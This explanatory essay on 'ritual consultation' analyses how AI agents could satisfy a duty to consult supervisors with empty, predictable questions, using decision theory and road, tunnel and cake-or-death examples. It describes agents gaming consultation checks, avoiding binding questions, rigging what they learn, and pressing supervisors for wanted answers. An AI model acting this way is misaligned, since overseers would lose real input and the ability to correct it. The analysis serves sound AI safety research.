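# Ritual consultation through questions with predictable answers

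## An agent that must ask people before it acts

Ritual consultation means meeting a duty to consult people by asking them questions that cannot affect the decision. The practice is familiar in human organisations. In AI safety, the worry concerns agents, which are AI systems that choose their own actions to maximise a score, called the objective. Designers who do not fully trust the objective may add a consultation requirement, which is a rule that obliges the agent to ask a person before acting or a term in the objective that rewards it for asking. If the requirement counts only the asking, an agent that predicts people well can meet it with questions whose answers it already knows, and then do what it would have done anyway. The claim that an agent would do this deliberately is so far a theoretical prediction.

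### Why a designer would want questions

Nobody knows how to write an objective in advance that would be right in every situation an agent might meet. People who give instructions leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention, and having them list their preferences does not solve the problem. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the assumption, which it finds dominant in the field, that preferences adequately represent human values. It argues that preferences miss the "thick semantic content" of those values. A supervisor who ranks a road through a marsh above a road around it has told the agent very little about what the marsh means to her or which facts would make her reverse the ranking.

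Asking also makes the designer's job easier. An employer can tell a human assistant to be useful, to stay well clear of anything the employer would find terrible, and to do nothing when in doubt. The assistant can manage this by watching, asking many questions in the early months, and acting once several signs agree. Working out a formula for everything the employer values and maximizing it would be far harder, and any mistake in the formula would directly affect the result.

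New situations make the trouble worse. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has worked on what he calls concept extrapolation, which AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) describes as taking the concepts an AI has and extending them sensibly to cases where things are different. A system that can tell whether a picture contains a hot dog may meet an unfamiliar combination of sausage and bread that may or may not count as one. Words for values can become unclear in the same way. Someone may have cared about honour all her life, then find that it covers several narrower ideas, such as reputation and keeping one's word, which used to agree and now conflict. Her old commitment doesn't settle which of them she should still care about.

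Sometimes the supervisor already has a view on the new case, and the agent can learn it by asking. At other times she has no view yet because nobody has put the case to her, and a question can only start her thinking. She may need facts and time before she can form a view, and her answer may depend on the order of the agent's questions. One suggestion in such cases is to ask her how she would like to be asked.

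People disagree about how unfinished human values are. *very different very adequate outcomes* prompted an exchange about mixing two candidate utility functions (numerical measures of how good an outcome is) with a weight q. A critic pointed out that if a change in q halved the value of the function that turned out to be correct, the loss would equal a 50% risk of existential catastrophe. The reply was that humans are "underdefined systems" with no true value of q, so one can only judge a choice of q by other parts of the same unfinished preferences. Both views give an agent reason to consult people, because a wrong guess can do great harm if there is a correct answer, and if there is none yet, guessing settles something that was the person's to settle.

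An agent that predicts people's preferences well still needs to ask them before it acts, because its actions can produce the preferences it predicts. If it injects someone with heroin on the ground that she will want more afterwards, its prediction may be perfectly accurate, but only because the injection made her want it.

### Agents built to ask

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people want, have discussed Armstrong's ideas and sketched an agent that asks questions for such reasons. The agent uses rough tests to rule out any plan that looks even slightly as if it would cause destruction, displease the supervisor, or tamper with the agent's own motives. Doing nothing is always allowed. Since almost every plan looks a little doubtful, the agent may end up doing nothing. So the designer also gives it a motive to find out whether a forbidden plan is acceptable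 after all, mainly by asking the supervisor.

Suppose an agent is trying to stop global warming and finds a plan that would work but would change the world in unprecedented ways. The agent has a reason to carry out the plan but is forbidden to do so unless its supervisor lifts the ban. It therefore has to ask her about the plan itself, since a chat about some other topic would leave the ban in place.

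A critic of the sketch objected that if an agent searches for plans that pass a hand-written test, it will find some that pass but violate a standard nobody wrote down. The objection applies well beyond this design. The rule "Ask a person before acting" is itself a hand-written test, and an agent can search for ways to pass it.

Mathematical work on asking for help has so far avoided this problem by giving the agent very little choice of question. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), an agent observes an input at each time step and then either acts or queries a mentor, who shows what it would do with that input. The payoff of a step is the probability of getting through it without catastrophe, given that none has happened before, and the agent tries to maximise the product of all the payoffs. This is a severe standard, since an agent that is 99% safe at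 each of 100 steps has only about a 37% chance of getting through all of them. The aim is for the agent's performance to come arbitrarily close to the mentor's over a long enough run, while the rate of queries falls towards zero.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives a procedure for deciding when to ask. The agent starts with a default algorithm that does well when catastrophe is not possible, and computes what that algorithm would do in the current state. It then measures the distance to the nearest recorded state paired with the same action. If the distance is small, the agent follows the default; otherwise it asks. The cut-off is T^(−1/(n+1)), where T is the number of time steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. With 10,000 steps, the cut-off is 0.01 for one dimension and 0.1 for three. The cut-off falls as T grows, so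 in a longer run the current state must be closer to a recorded one for the agent to act without asking.

In both models the agent can ask only one question, in effect "what would you do here?", and the answer concerns the situation it is in. Such an agent might ask too rarely, but it cannot ask about something else, as an agent that asks questions in ordinary language could.

### Rules about asking and rules about finding out

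*Human Reflection*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, is a design pattern, a reusable template for people who build software. In this pattern, an agent collects feedback from humans and refines its plan accordingly. The pattern is meant to ensure that the agent captures human preference "fully and correctly" and to give users a timely way to contest what the agent produces.

A designer who wants an agent to consult its supervisor can require it to collect feedback or to learn what the supervisor prefers. She might write that the agent must ask the supervisor at least one question before construction starts, and anyone reading the log can confirm that it did. Or she might write that the agent must find out what the supervisor thinks about any part of the plan the supervisor would care about, and let that shape the plan. The designer wants the second, but counting questions can't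 confirm it. Somebody has to judge what the supervisor would care about and whether the plan really changed in response. The first is tempting to write because it is easy to check and leaves little to argue over.

An observer outside the exchange, such as an auditor or a regulator, has to judge whether the consultation was real. The observer usually has a record of the questions and answers, but that record may not show which answers the agent expected.

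### The road and the wetland

In an invented example, an agent has to build a road but must first ask its supervisor at least one question. It can take the short route, which means draining a wetland, or go around the wetland. The supervisor may or may not mind losing the wetland, and the two routes are worth the following to her and to the agent.

| Route | Worth to the supervisor if she does not mind (probability 0.7) | Worth to her if she minds (probability 0.3) | The agent's own score |
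|---|---|---|---|
| Drain the wetland | +10 | −20 | 10 |
| Go round | +4 | +4 | 4 |

The agent's objective is faulty because her opinion has no effect on any route's score. A designer would want a consultation requirement for this sort of fault.

The agent can choose among three questions. Its forecast for each question is the probability it assigns to each possible answer before asking.

- **A:** "Should the road meet the safety code?" The forecast is 99.9% yes.
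- **B:** "May I drain the wetland?" The forecast is 70% yes.
- **C:** "Green signs or blue?" The forecast is 50% for each.

The agent asks A, whether the road should meet the safety code, and the supervisor says yes, of course it should. The rule requires only one question, so the agent is now free to build. It builds a road that meets the code and drains the wetland, which nobody mentioned. Draining the wetland scored higher on the agent's objective, by 10 to 4, both before and after the conversation.

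Draining is a poor choice for the supervisor even before anyone learns whether she minds. It is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 to her on average, while going round is worth 4. An agent that shared her values and couldn't ask her anything would have taken the longer route.

A is an empty question, meaning that its possible answers, weighted by their probability and by what is at stake, make almost no difference to how good the agent's decision is for the person consulted. C is also empty, although nobody can predict the answer, because the agent learns something about her taste in signs but does not change the road's route. A question whose answer is 99.9% predictable is still worth asking if the one-in-a-thousand answer would avert a large enough disaster. Decision theory's measure for such comparisons is the value of information.

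B is about the right subject, but it protects her only if the answer is binding, meaning that the agent must act on it even when another action would score higher on its objective. If the agent asks B, hears "no" and drains the wetland anyway, she is no better off than if it had asked about the signs. A binding "no" sends the road round the wetland and lowers the agent's score by 6 points, which gives the agent a motive to ask something else, and the rule as written allows that. Making every answer binding does not repair the rule, because the agent can ask A instead, obey the answer and still drain the wetland.

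Ritual consultation is meeting a consultation requirement by asking empty questions. The definition doesn't depend on the agent's intent. An agent might ask A out of clumsiness, or because it learned from examples full of routine checks. Theory predicts the strategic form, in which the agent picks A because A leaves its plan unchanged. This form is also harder to correct, because an agent that gets better at choosing questions will get better at choosing empty ones.

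Ritual consultation need not involve lying. In the road example, the supervisor gives her honest opinion, the agent follows it, and the transcript is accurate. The agent has not skipped the consultation either. Skipping it would break the rule openly and leave a gap in the log that any observer could spot, whereas this log shows one question and one answer, as the rule requires.

Pressing for a wanted answer comes closer to ritual consultation. An agent that does this raises the wetland, but it asks whether it may clear some boggy ground and save the town a year of roadworks, or it waits until late on a Friday to ask. It needs her approval and tries to influence her to get it. Proposals to stop the agent from wording its own queries are aimed mainly at this danger. The agent that asks about the safety code has no need to influence her, so it leaves her opinion of the wetland unchanged and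 never hears it.

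## What an answer is worth to the agent that asks

The road-building agent never heard what its supervisor thought of the wetland. Decision theory measures what hearing it would have been worth as the value of information (VoI), the expected gain from choosing after the answer instead of before. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, worked out how to calculate it for business decisions in which someone can run an experiment before acting. Asking a person a question is a small experiment whose outcomes are the possible answers.

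### Choosing before and after the answer

The method starts from lists of the available actions, the possible states of the world and the possible outcomes of the experiment, with a probability for each state and outcome and a utility for every combination. The agent works out which action would be best after each outcome, then averages the values of those best actions, weighting each by the probability of its outcome. Raiffa and Schlaifer call this "preposterior" analysis, because it takes place before the experiment but uses the beliefs the agent would hold afterwards. An agent deciding whether to ask has to consider every answer that might come, although only the answer that arrives will matter afterwards.

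As a formula:

VoI = Σₖ P(answer k) × maxₐ E[U(a) | answer k] − maxₐ E[U(a)] − cost of asking

Here U(a) is how good action a turns out to be, E is the average over whatever the agent does not know, and max is the highest such average across the possible actions.

If the agent doesn't ask, its best choice by the supervisor's values is to go round, which is worth 4 to her, since draining is worth only 1 on average. Suppose instead that the agent asks B ("May I drain the wetland?"), she answers truthfully, and the agent then does what is best for her. With probability 0.7 she says yes and gets the short road, worth 10. With probability 0.3 she says no and gets the longer one, worth 4. The average is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2, so the answer is worth 8.2 − 4 = 4.2. If answering takes time and effort that she values at 1 point, the net gain is 3.2. If she values that time and effort at more than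 4.2, the agent should go round without asking.

The empty questions, A (the safety code) and C (the colour of the signs), are worth 0 even if asking is free. C is arguably an exception if the agent also chooses the signs and getting her favourite colour is worth 0.1 to her. Picking without asking then gives her 0.05 on average and picking after asking gives her 0.1, so C is worth 0.05, or 1/84 of what B is worth.

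All of this uses her values. By the agent's own score, which ignores her opinion, B is worth 0 as well.

In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Krueger, Evans and colleagues studied agents that give up some reward each time they check how well they are doing. An ideal agent would check only when the expected value of the information exceeds the reward it gives up. The researchers estimate that value by comparing how well an agent would do with the information and without it. Some information has no value by this measure. Every game of chess starts from the same board, so learning how good the starting position is doesn't help anyone play better. One of their test environments is a long corridor with a fork at the end, where only the two places beyond the fork are worth asking about. Question A is like a question about the corridor, because the road will meet the safety code on either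 route.

Answers can also be unreliable. Suppose the supervisor is away and a deputy answers for her, guessing her view correctly 90% of the time. After a "yes" there is still a 4.5% chance that she minds. Draining is still the better choice, but the value of the answer drops from 4.2 to 3.06. A deputy who guesses correctly only 60% of the time is no use, because the agent would do the same thing whichever way he answered. A "yes" from him lowers the chance that she minds from 30% to 22%, and at 22% going round is still better.

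Yet two such deputies can be worth asking, provided they guess independently. Two yeses lower the chance that she minds to 16%, which is low enough to justify draining, so the pair of answers is worth 0.36 although either one alone is worth 0. Krueger and colleagues warn that an agent that values observations one at a time stops gathering them too early, because a single extra observation usually doesn't change which option looks best. Anyone who judges a consultation question by question could make the same mistake and dismiss the first question of a useful series as empty.

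### Why a certain answer is worth nothing

If the agent is certain what the supervisor will say, hearing her answer does not change its beliefs. The best action and its expected value stay the same, so asking only uses up her time.

Nearly certain answers come close to this because of a rule of probability. An agent's current belief must equal the average of the beliefs it expects to hold after each possible answer, weighted by the probability of that answer. An agent that expects to be more worried on average after asking ought to be more worried already. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, writes the rule as Cr(S) = Σₖ Cr(S/Eₖ) Cr(Eₖ), where Cr is the strength of a belief, S a state of the world and Eₖ one of the answers. For example, the 90% deputy says yes 66% of the time, which leaves a 4.5% chance that she minds, and no 34% of the time, which raises the chance to 79.4%.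 The weighted average is 30%, the same as before the agent asked.

The rule tightly limits how far an expected answer can change the agent's beliefs. Suppose A did have some connection with the wetland, and the agent is 99.9% sure of a "yes" and thinks there is a 30% chance that she minds. After a "yes", that chance must lie between 29.93% and 30.03%, however strong the connection. Only a "no" could change it by much.

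### Uncertain answers and useful answers

Being unable to predict an answer is not enough reason for the agent to ask the question. Answer entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is, in bits. It is the sum of each possible answer's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. A certain answer has 0 bits, and a yes-or-no answer with even odds has 1.

| Question | Forecast | Answer entropy | VoI for the supervisor |
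|---|---|---|---|
| A: safety code | 99.9% yes | about 0.01 bits | 0 |
| B: wetland | 70% yes | 0.88 bits | 4.2 |
| C: colour of the signs | 50% for each | 1 bit | 0 |

An agent that went by entropy would ask about the signs.

Information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about a chosen unknown, is a better guide, but only if somebody chooses the right one. C yields 1 bit about her taste in signs and nothing about the wetland. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, derived such a measure from the work of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. He applied it to experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". The supervisor just wants a good road, but a scientist who wants knowledge for its own sake can value information itself, which is the idea behind the title of *Expected Information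 as Expected Utility* (1979).

An answer can also have high entropy and carry almost no information about anything. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) imagine a self-driving car that is learning how fast its owner likes to merge into traffic, somewhere between 20 and 30 miles per hour. To cut the range in half, the car asks whether she would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1. She can't feel the difference, so her reply is close to a coin toss. It has nearly a full bit of entropy but tells the car almost nothing about her preference. Bıyık and colleagues therefore look for questions that are informative to the robot and easy for the person. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* describes a related problem, in which learners that pick the most ambiguous question they can find may end up asking people "weird" questions.

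*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) compared two rules for deciding when an agent should ask its user a question. The agent drives on a crowded simulated highway without knowing which lane, speed and following distance the user prefers, and it can ask which of two manoeuvres the user would rather see. Under the first rule, it estimates the value of information of each possible question and asks the most valuable one if that value passes a threshold. Under the second, it asks whenever its estimate of how good its best action is is very uncertain. With a simulated expert answering, the agent scored higher and needed fewer questions under the first rule. Its objective was to drive as the user wanted, so it had no incentive to avoid a valuable question.

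### Predictable answers that are worth a great deal

Every night, an agent runs the pumps that flood a tunnel for cleaning. It first asks the night foreman, "May I start?" He says yes unless a repair crew is still inside, which happens one night in a hundred. Starting the pumps gains 20 if the tunnel is empty and loses 1,000 if it is not, while leaving them off is worth 0.

If the agent doesn't ask, its best choice is to start the pumps, which gains it 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 9.8 on average. If it asks and obeys, it gains 20 on 99 nights out of 100 and nothing on the other, an average of 19.8. The answer is therefore worth 10, more than twice as much as the answer about the wetland, although it carries only 0.08 bits of information. All of that value comes from the "no", which prevents a loss of 1,000 on one night in 100.

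The value of asking stops growing once the possible loss reaches 1,980. At that point, starting the pumps without asking is worth 0 and the answer is worth 19.8. Above it, a sensible agent that couldn't ask would leave the pumps off, so the answer is still worth 19.8 however large the loss. The foreman's usual "yes" is then the valuable answer, because it lets the work go ahead.

A rule against predictable questions would therefore eliminate the foreman's check. The foreman and the supervisor who confirms the safety code both give the expected answer almost every time, but the agent would act differently on an unexpected answer from the foreman than on one from the supervisor.

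### A remark expected once in a hundred rounds

The agent might save effort by predicting the foreman's answer on most nights instead of asking. Yudkowsky (2015), an AI safety researcher, discussed a similar scheme with Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment. They called an AI that carries out a person's orders a genie. A "pseudo-genie" would mostly predict what the person would say and act on the prediction, so the person would handle perhaps one round in a hundred and the AI would simulate the rest.

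Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine an important remark that the person would make in at least one round out of 100. In any single round, it is reasonable to predict that she won't make it, since that is the most likely outcome. But if the AI predicts the most likely outcome every time, the remark never appears, and its absence from all 100 rounds could be catastrophic. Suppose she has a 1% chance of making the remark in each round, independently of the others. The chance that she makes it at least once is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. So although the AI can be 99% sure that she won't make the remark in a given round, the chance that she never makes it in 100 rounds is only about 37%.

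He expected Christiano to reply that if the person hadn't made the remark by the 99th round, she would be very likely to make it in the 100th, so leaving it out there would be a plain prediction error. That reply works if she has been holding back something she is sure to say eventually, but it fails for the tunnel, where the agent can't infer from 99 quiet nights whether a crew is inside tonight. Yudkowsky himself answered that a system with partial coverage might well make this kind of error, and that there may be no final round, just a slow decline over a million simulated ones.

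The VoI formula avoids the mistake because it uses the whole forecast, including the 1% chance of a "no". An agent that replaces the forecast with its most likely answer discards that chance, which is the only thing that gave the question value. If the agent instead simulated answers at random, with "no" one time in a hundred, it would get the right number of refusals, but they wouldn't match the nights when the real answer would be "no".

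### When the forecast is wrong

So far the agent's probabilities have been correct. Suppose instead that the road-building agent wants what is best for its supervisor but thinks there is only a 1% chance that she minds losing the wetland, when the evidence supports 30%. At 1%, draining is worth 9.7 and asking first is worth 9.94, so the agent values the answer at 0.24. At 30%, draining is worth 1 and asking first is worth 8.2, so the answer is really worth 7.2. If asking reduces the value by 0.5, the agent won't ask, because its overconfidence makes it undervalue the question that would correct its mistake.

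Good calibration, meaning that the things a system calls 90% likely happen about 90% of the time, helps but isn't enough. *KnowRL* (2025), which trains language models to judge what they know, notes that calibrated confidence can signal when an answer might be wrong but does not guarantee that a model is consistent about what it knows. Yudkowsky doubts that the AI systems people would want to build could make knowably reliable predictions at the most critical moments. He describes ten barrels that a person can look into and an AI can't. The first nine hold red balls, and the person says "red" each time. For the tenth, which holds white balls, the AI predicts "red", a reasonable guess from its data even though anyone who could see the balls would find it absurd.

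One remedy is for the learner to ask whenever it can't be sure its prediction is accurate. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) formalizes this idea as the KWIK framework. An opponent presents cases one at a time, and for each the learner either predicts the answer or says "I don't know" and then observes it. With probability at least 1 − δ, all its predictions in the run must be within ε of the truth. The number of times it can say "I don't know" is also limited, so it can't avoid predicting indefinitely.

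Their example is a bar with n regulars. One of them is an instigator, and a fight breaks out whenever he is there, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. The learner has to predict which evenings will end in a fight, without knowing who the two are. It keeps a list of every pair that fits the evenings so far. If every pair on the list gives the same prediction, it makes that prediction. If the predictions differ, it says "I don't know", finds out what happened and crosses off at least one pair. Ten regulars can form 1,024 groups but only 90 pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the learner says "I don't know" at most 90 times.

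The same scheme works for predicting a person's answers. Arbital describes a learner with 100 experts, at least one of them good. If all the experts with a good record so far roughly agree on what the person will say, the learner gives their prediction. Otherwise it asks the person and uses her reply to score the experts. Arbital adds that such guarantees are hard to prove for anything much richer than a small set of experts or a simple linear rule.

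Li and colleagues guarantee accuracy only if the truth is somewhere on the learner's list. If two of the regulars start fights, every pair on the list is wrong, and the learner may be confidently mistaken, like the AI with the barrels. Refusing to guess can also require far more requests than a guessing learner makes mistakes. In one simple family of rules, several yes-or-no conditions must all hold at once. With n conditions to choose from, a learner allowed to guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need a number of requests that grows like 2^(n/2). For n = 40, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with about a million requests.

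A KWIK learner also decides when to ask without considering what depends on the answer. When answers vary by chance, it has to learn their probability. For a biased coin, *Knows What It Knows* allows (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) observations. By that formula, estimating the foreman's 1% chance of saying no to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 nights, or some fifty years. The learner would then report that he says no about one night in a hundred and would stop asking him. His answer would still be worth 10 every night, because the learner can't tell from the probability whether the tunnel is empty tonight.

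### Free information and the freedom to use it

Under fairly general conditions, an agent has no reason to turn down a free answer. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) sets out the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 proof of this. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Good answered that a bettor who looks at free evidence before choosing can expect to do at least as well as one who chooses straight away.

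The proof compares an agent that acts before the answer with one that waits for it. The first has to pick one action for all possible answers, so the best it can get is the highest average value of any single action. The second can pick the best action for each answer, so it gets the average of those best values. Waiting can't be worse, since the agent can still pick the same action every time. For the road and the supervisor's values, the actions average 1 and 4, so choosing now gives 4, and waiting for the answer to B gives 8.2. There is no gain when the same action is best after every possible answer, as with A and C.

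Torsell finds a closely related argument that predates Good's in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and notes that Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note that stayed unpublished for decades. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended the theorem to evidence that leaves the agent uncertain of what it has learned, which suits conversations in which people mumble or contradict themselves.

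The theorem concerns averages, so a particular answer can still do harm. In 3% of cases the 90% deputy will say yes when the supervisor does mind, and she will then lose her wetland because the agent asked. Schwarz argues that the theorem's conclusion is false in general, because learning something can change what the options are worth. In one of his cases, a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography is better off not learning who the murderer is. In another, a psychologist has put a dollar in whichever of two boxes she expects a person to take, and someone offers that person a note that is 90% likely to name the right box. Without the note, he picks the box with the dollar. If he reads the note, he will follow it and can expect only 90 cents. (Schwarz assumes here that people judge an act by what it causes.) Questions about roads and wetlands rarely change what the options are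 worth, but a question that spoils a surprise would.

The most important condition for consultation is that the asker may use the answer as it sees fit. At every step of Good's proof, the agent chooses from the full list of actions whichever is best by its own values. The road-building agent with the faulty objective meets this condition as long as it may ignore the answer. Good's theorem then implies that B won't lower the agent's expected score, and in this case the agent scores 10 either way. If a "no" is binding, the agent can't choose draining after hearing one, and the value of the question to the agent can fall below zero.

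## Why an agent would choose questions that tell it nothing

How far below zero a question's value falls depends partly on what the agent gets for asking. Suppose the designer adds a bonus to the agent's objective, so that the agent maximises

score = U(the road it builds) + b × (consultations that count) − cost of asking

Here U is the agent's own objective, which gives 10 for draining the wetland and 4 for going round, and b is the bonus for each consultation. The cost is whatever the agent loses by asking, such as a day's delay. The bonus initially applies to only one consultation per road. A strict rule that the agent must ask once before building works like a bonus too large to give up.

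The bonus does not depend on what the agent asks about, and a sensible agent will take that into account when it picks a question.

### When the agent may ignore the answer

If the supervisor's answers aren't binding, the agent will drain the wetland whatever the supervisor says. Every question then has a payoff of 10 + b minus a deduction for asking it, so the agent picks the question with the smallest deduction.

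Suppose asking A (the safety code) lowers the agent's score by 0.1, because she can answer in a word. Asking C (the colour of the signs) lowers it by 0.2, because the agent has to send her samples, and asking B (the wetland) lowers it by 0.5, because she will want to see a map. The three scores are 9.9 + b, 9.8 + b and 9.5 + b, so the agent asks A. It has no motive to keep her away from the subject of the wetland, and avoids B only because the penalty is 0.4 points larger. If she had already seen the map and B had the smallest penalty, the agent would ask B, hear "no" and drain the wetland anyway. Reducing the penalty for important questions would therefore improve the log but not her road.

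### When the agent must obey the answer

Now suppose that answers are binding, and ignore the small penalties for asking. If the agent asks B, it has a 70% chance of hearing "yes" and draining the wetland for 10 points, and a 30% chance of hearing "no" and going around it for 4. Its expected score is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + b = 8.2 + b. If it asks A, it is certain to drain the wetland and score 10 + b. Asking B therefore lowers its expected score by 1.8 points, because it has a 30% chance of losing 6 points.

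The same question is worth +4.2 to the supervisor. Both she and the agent get 8.2 on average when the agent asks B and obeys, because both value the short road at 10 if she approves of it and the longer one at 4. But she compares 8.2 with the 4 she would get from the longer road without the answer, while the agent compares it with the 10 it would get from draining.

| What the agent does | Agent's score | Worth to the supervisor |
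|---|---|---|
| Drains without asking | 10 | 1 |
| Asks A, then drains | 10 + b | 1 |
| Asks B and obeys | 8.2 + b | 8.2 |
| Goes round without asking | 4 | 4 |

The ritual leaves her with 1 on average, the same as she would have got from this agent with no consultation requirement. She would have done better, with 4, if the agent had gone round without saying anything to her.

Good's theorem does not rule out this loss, because a binding "no" takes draining off the agent's list of actions. For a binding question, the VoI formula becomes

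value to the agent = Σₖ P(answer k) × max over actions allowed after k of E[U(a) | answer k] − maxₐ E[U(a)]

The first maximum now covers a shorter list than the second, so the difference can be negative. For B it is 8.2 − 10 = −1.8.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, worked out a similar case for agents that learn their values from people's answers, using an example from an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent can bake one cake or kill three people. It thinks it equally likely that it ought to value cakes or deaths, and it can ask which is right. It will then value whichever answer it hears. Each cake or death scores 1 if it is the right thing to value. If the agent doesn't ask, it will kill, because it expects to score 1.5 from killing and 0.5 from baking. Now suppose it has worked out from earlier observations that the answer will be "cake". Asking would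 commit it to baking one cake, for a score of 1, so it doesn't ask and kills three people. It knows what the answer would be, but only hearing it would change its values. Armstrong compares the agent's position to plausible deniability.

*Learning and manipulating learning* describes the same choice for an AI that meets two guards, one a liar and one truthful. The AI must work out which guard tells the truth, ask that guard whether humans prefer cake or death, and take the answer as correct. Suppose it is almost sure that the red guard is truthful and will say "cake", but deaths are much easier to produce than cake. Its best policy is to avoid the red guard. It can delay the visit indefinitely, because it isn't committed to cake until it hears the answer.

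These agents can avoid an unwelcome answer by asking nobody. The road-building agent has to ask something, so it avoids B by asking A.

### Raising the bonus

A designer who raises b to encourage more consultation won't change the gap between A and B, because both earn the same bonus. If b is 1, A scores 11 and B scores 9.2. If b is 100, they score 110 and 108.2, so A still leads by 1.8.

A larger bonus does affect whether the agent asks at all. Draining in silence earns 10, so asking A is worthwhile once b exceeds the reward lost by asking. If B were the only question available, the agent would ask it for a bonus of more than 1.8 plus that loss. An agent that picks its own questions never has to ask B to get the bonus while a harmless question is left.

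If every question earns b, a larger bonus gets the supervisor more questions. After the safety code and the signs, the agent asks about lane markings, crash barriers and who should cut the ribbon, as long as b exceeds the cost of each question. It comes to B only when it has run out of harmless questions, and there are many of those.

### Habits learned in training

An agent can end up asking A without making these calculations. Developers train many AI systems by trial and error. The system acts, a program scores the result, and training adjusts the system's policy, its learned rule for choosing actions, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Over many practice roads like this one, runs that opened with A would average 10 + b and those that opened with B would average 8.2 + b. Training would push the policy towards A even if the policy didn't predict her answer.

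Generic questions are also easier to learn. A policy can ask "Should the road meet the safety code?" about any road, so every practice run can reinforce that question. "May I drain the wetland?" applies only when a road crosses a wetland, which the policy has to recognise before it can ask. If both questions earn the same bonus, training gives the policy little reason to learn the harder one. The system will then probably ask safe, generic questions out of habit, without any plan. This argument is also a prediction, although experiments on how language models ask questions bear on it more directly than on deliberate avoidance.

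A comment in the discussion of *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences* describes a related danger. If developers train how a system acts but keep fixed the rule it uses to infer a person's preferences from what happens, the system will tend to learn actions that lead the rule to infer preferences that are easy to satisfy. A rule that counts questions is also fixed, so a policy has plenty of time to learn how to satisfy it.

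### Making the agent prefer to ask

A designer could try to solve the problem by making the agent prefer asking to acting. An example from a discussion among alignment researchers shows how this can fail. An agent learns its reward function, the rule that scores its actions, from what it observes. The designer has ensured that every reward function it could learn scores "ask the human whether to do X" higher than "do X". The agent is deciding whether to give a person heroin or ask her first. If it gives her heroin, it will see her look of ecstasy and learn a reward function that scores giving her heroin at 5 and asking at 7.

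The agent may not ask, even though this reward function gives 7 for asking and 5 for giving her heroin, because it learns this function only by giving her the drug. Suppose that she would refuse if it asked first, and that the agent would then learn a reward function that gives, say, 1 for asking and −1 for giving her heroin. Asking scores higher under both functions. But the agent scores each action under the function that action would lead it to learn, so it compares 1 for asking with 5 for giving her heroin, and gives her the heroin.

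In this version of the example, asking would have scored higher under either reward function. *Why we want unbiased learning processes* warns that an agent whose actions influence what it learns may choose an action that is certain to be worse by every reward function it could be learning. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020) studies when such influence is possible. It shows that whenever an agent can rig its learning, meaning steer what it will conclude on average, one can relabel the possible reward functions so that the agent's best policy has this defect.

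The designer's preference ranks asking above acting within each reward function, but the agent gets around it by choosing which reward function it will have. Even if the agent couldn't influence its reward function, the preference would give it a poor reason to ask. If asking always earns more than acting, the agent will ask even when it is certain of the answer, and if it can earn the reward repeatedly, it may keep asking and never act.

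### What better forecasting changes

The agent in the heroin example has to predict how the person will react. *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences* prompted a debate on this point. One side argued that an agent that can't predict heroin's effect might give someone a dose to find out whether she likes it, while an agent that can predict it will give her the drug because she will then ask for more.

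Forecasting also changes what Armstrong's agent does. Before it can predict the answer, it gives "cake" and "death" even odds, so asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. That is better than the 1.5 it expects from keeping quiet, so it asks. Once it foresees "cake", asking is worth only 1 and it stops. (Armstrong also describes a cruder design, which judges its later choices by its present, undecided values. That agent expects only 1 from asking even when it can't predict the answer, so it never asks.)

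Better forecasts give the road-building agent more questions it can safely ask. The agent's expected loss from a binding question is the probability of an unwelcome answer multiplied by what the agent would lose if it got that answer. Suppose the designer no longer accepts questions about safety codes and signs, and now requires a binding question about one of ten natural features on the route. As with the wetland, there is a 30% chance that the supervisor minds losing any given feature, and a "no" would make the agent lose 6 points. Without further information, the agent loses 1.8 points on average, whichever feature it asks about.

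Now suppose the agent has a model of her that predicts her view correctly 99% of the time. The model will predict a "yes" for about seven of the ten features. For each of those, the chance of a "no" is about 0.4%, and the expected loss from asking drops from 1.8 to less than 0.03. The agent asks about one of the seven, gets permission and clears all ten. She probably minded about three of the ten, and the agent almost certainly didn't ask about any of those.

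An agent that shared her values could use the same skill to her benefit. If it had only the original wetland to consider, it could drain the wetland when it predicted a "yes" and go round when it predicted a "no". It would get her 8.09 on average without asking her anything, almost as much as the 8.2 from a truthful answer.

An agent that words its own questions can also make an answer predictable by supplying it. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that guards the private part of an internet forum and earns a reward for admitting users who know the password. If the bot can send only one fixed message asking for the password, it cannot cheat. If it can send any message, it does best by telling every user the password and then letting them in.

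### When the argument fails

The agent with the wetland gives no weight to its supervisor's values. Suppose instead that it gives weight w to her values and weight 1 − w to its faulty score. After asking A, draining is worth w × 1 + (1 − w) × 10 = 10 − 9w. Asking B and obeying is still worth 8.2, since she and the agent agree on what the road is worth in that case. Asking B is worth more once w is above 0.2, so an agent that gives her values a little more than a fifth of the weight will ask about the wetland, even though most of its objective is still the faulty score.

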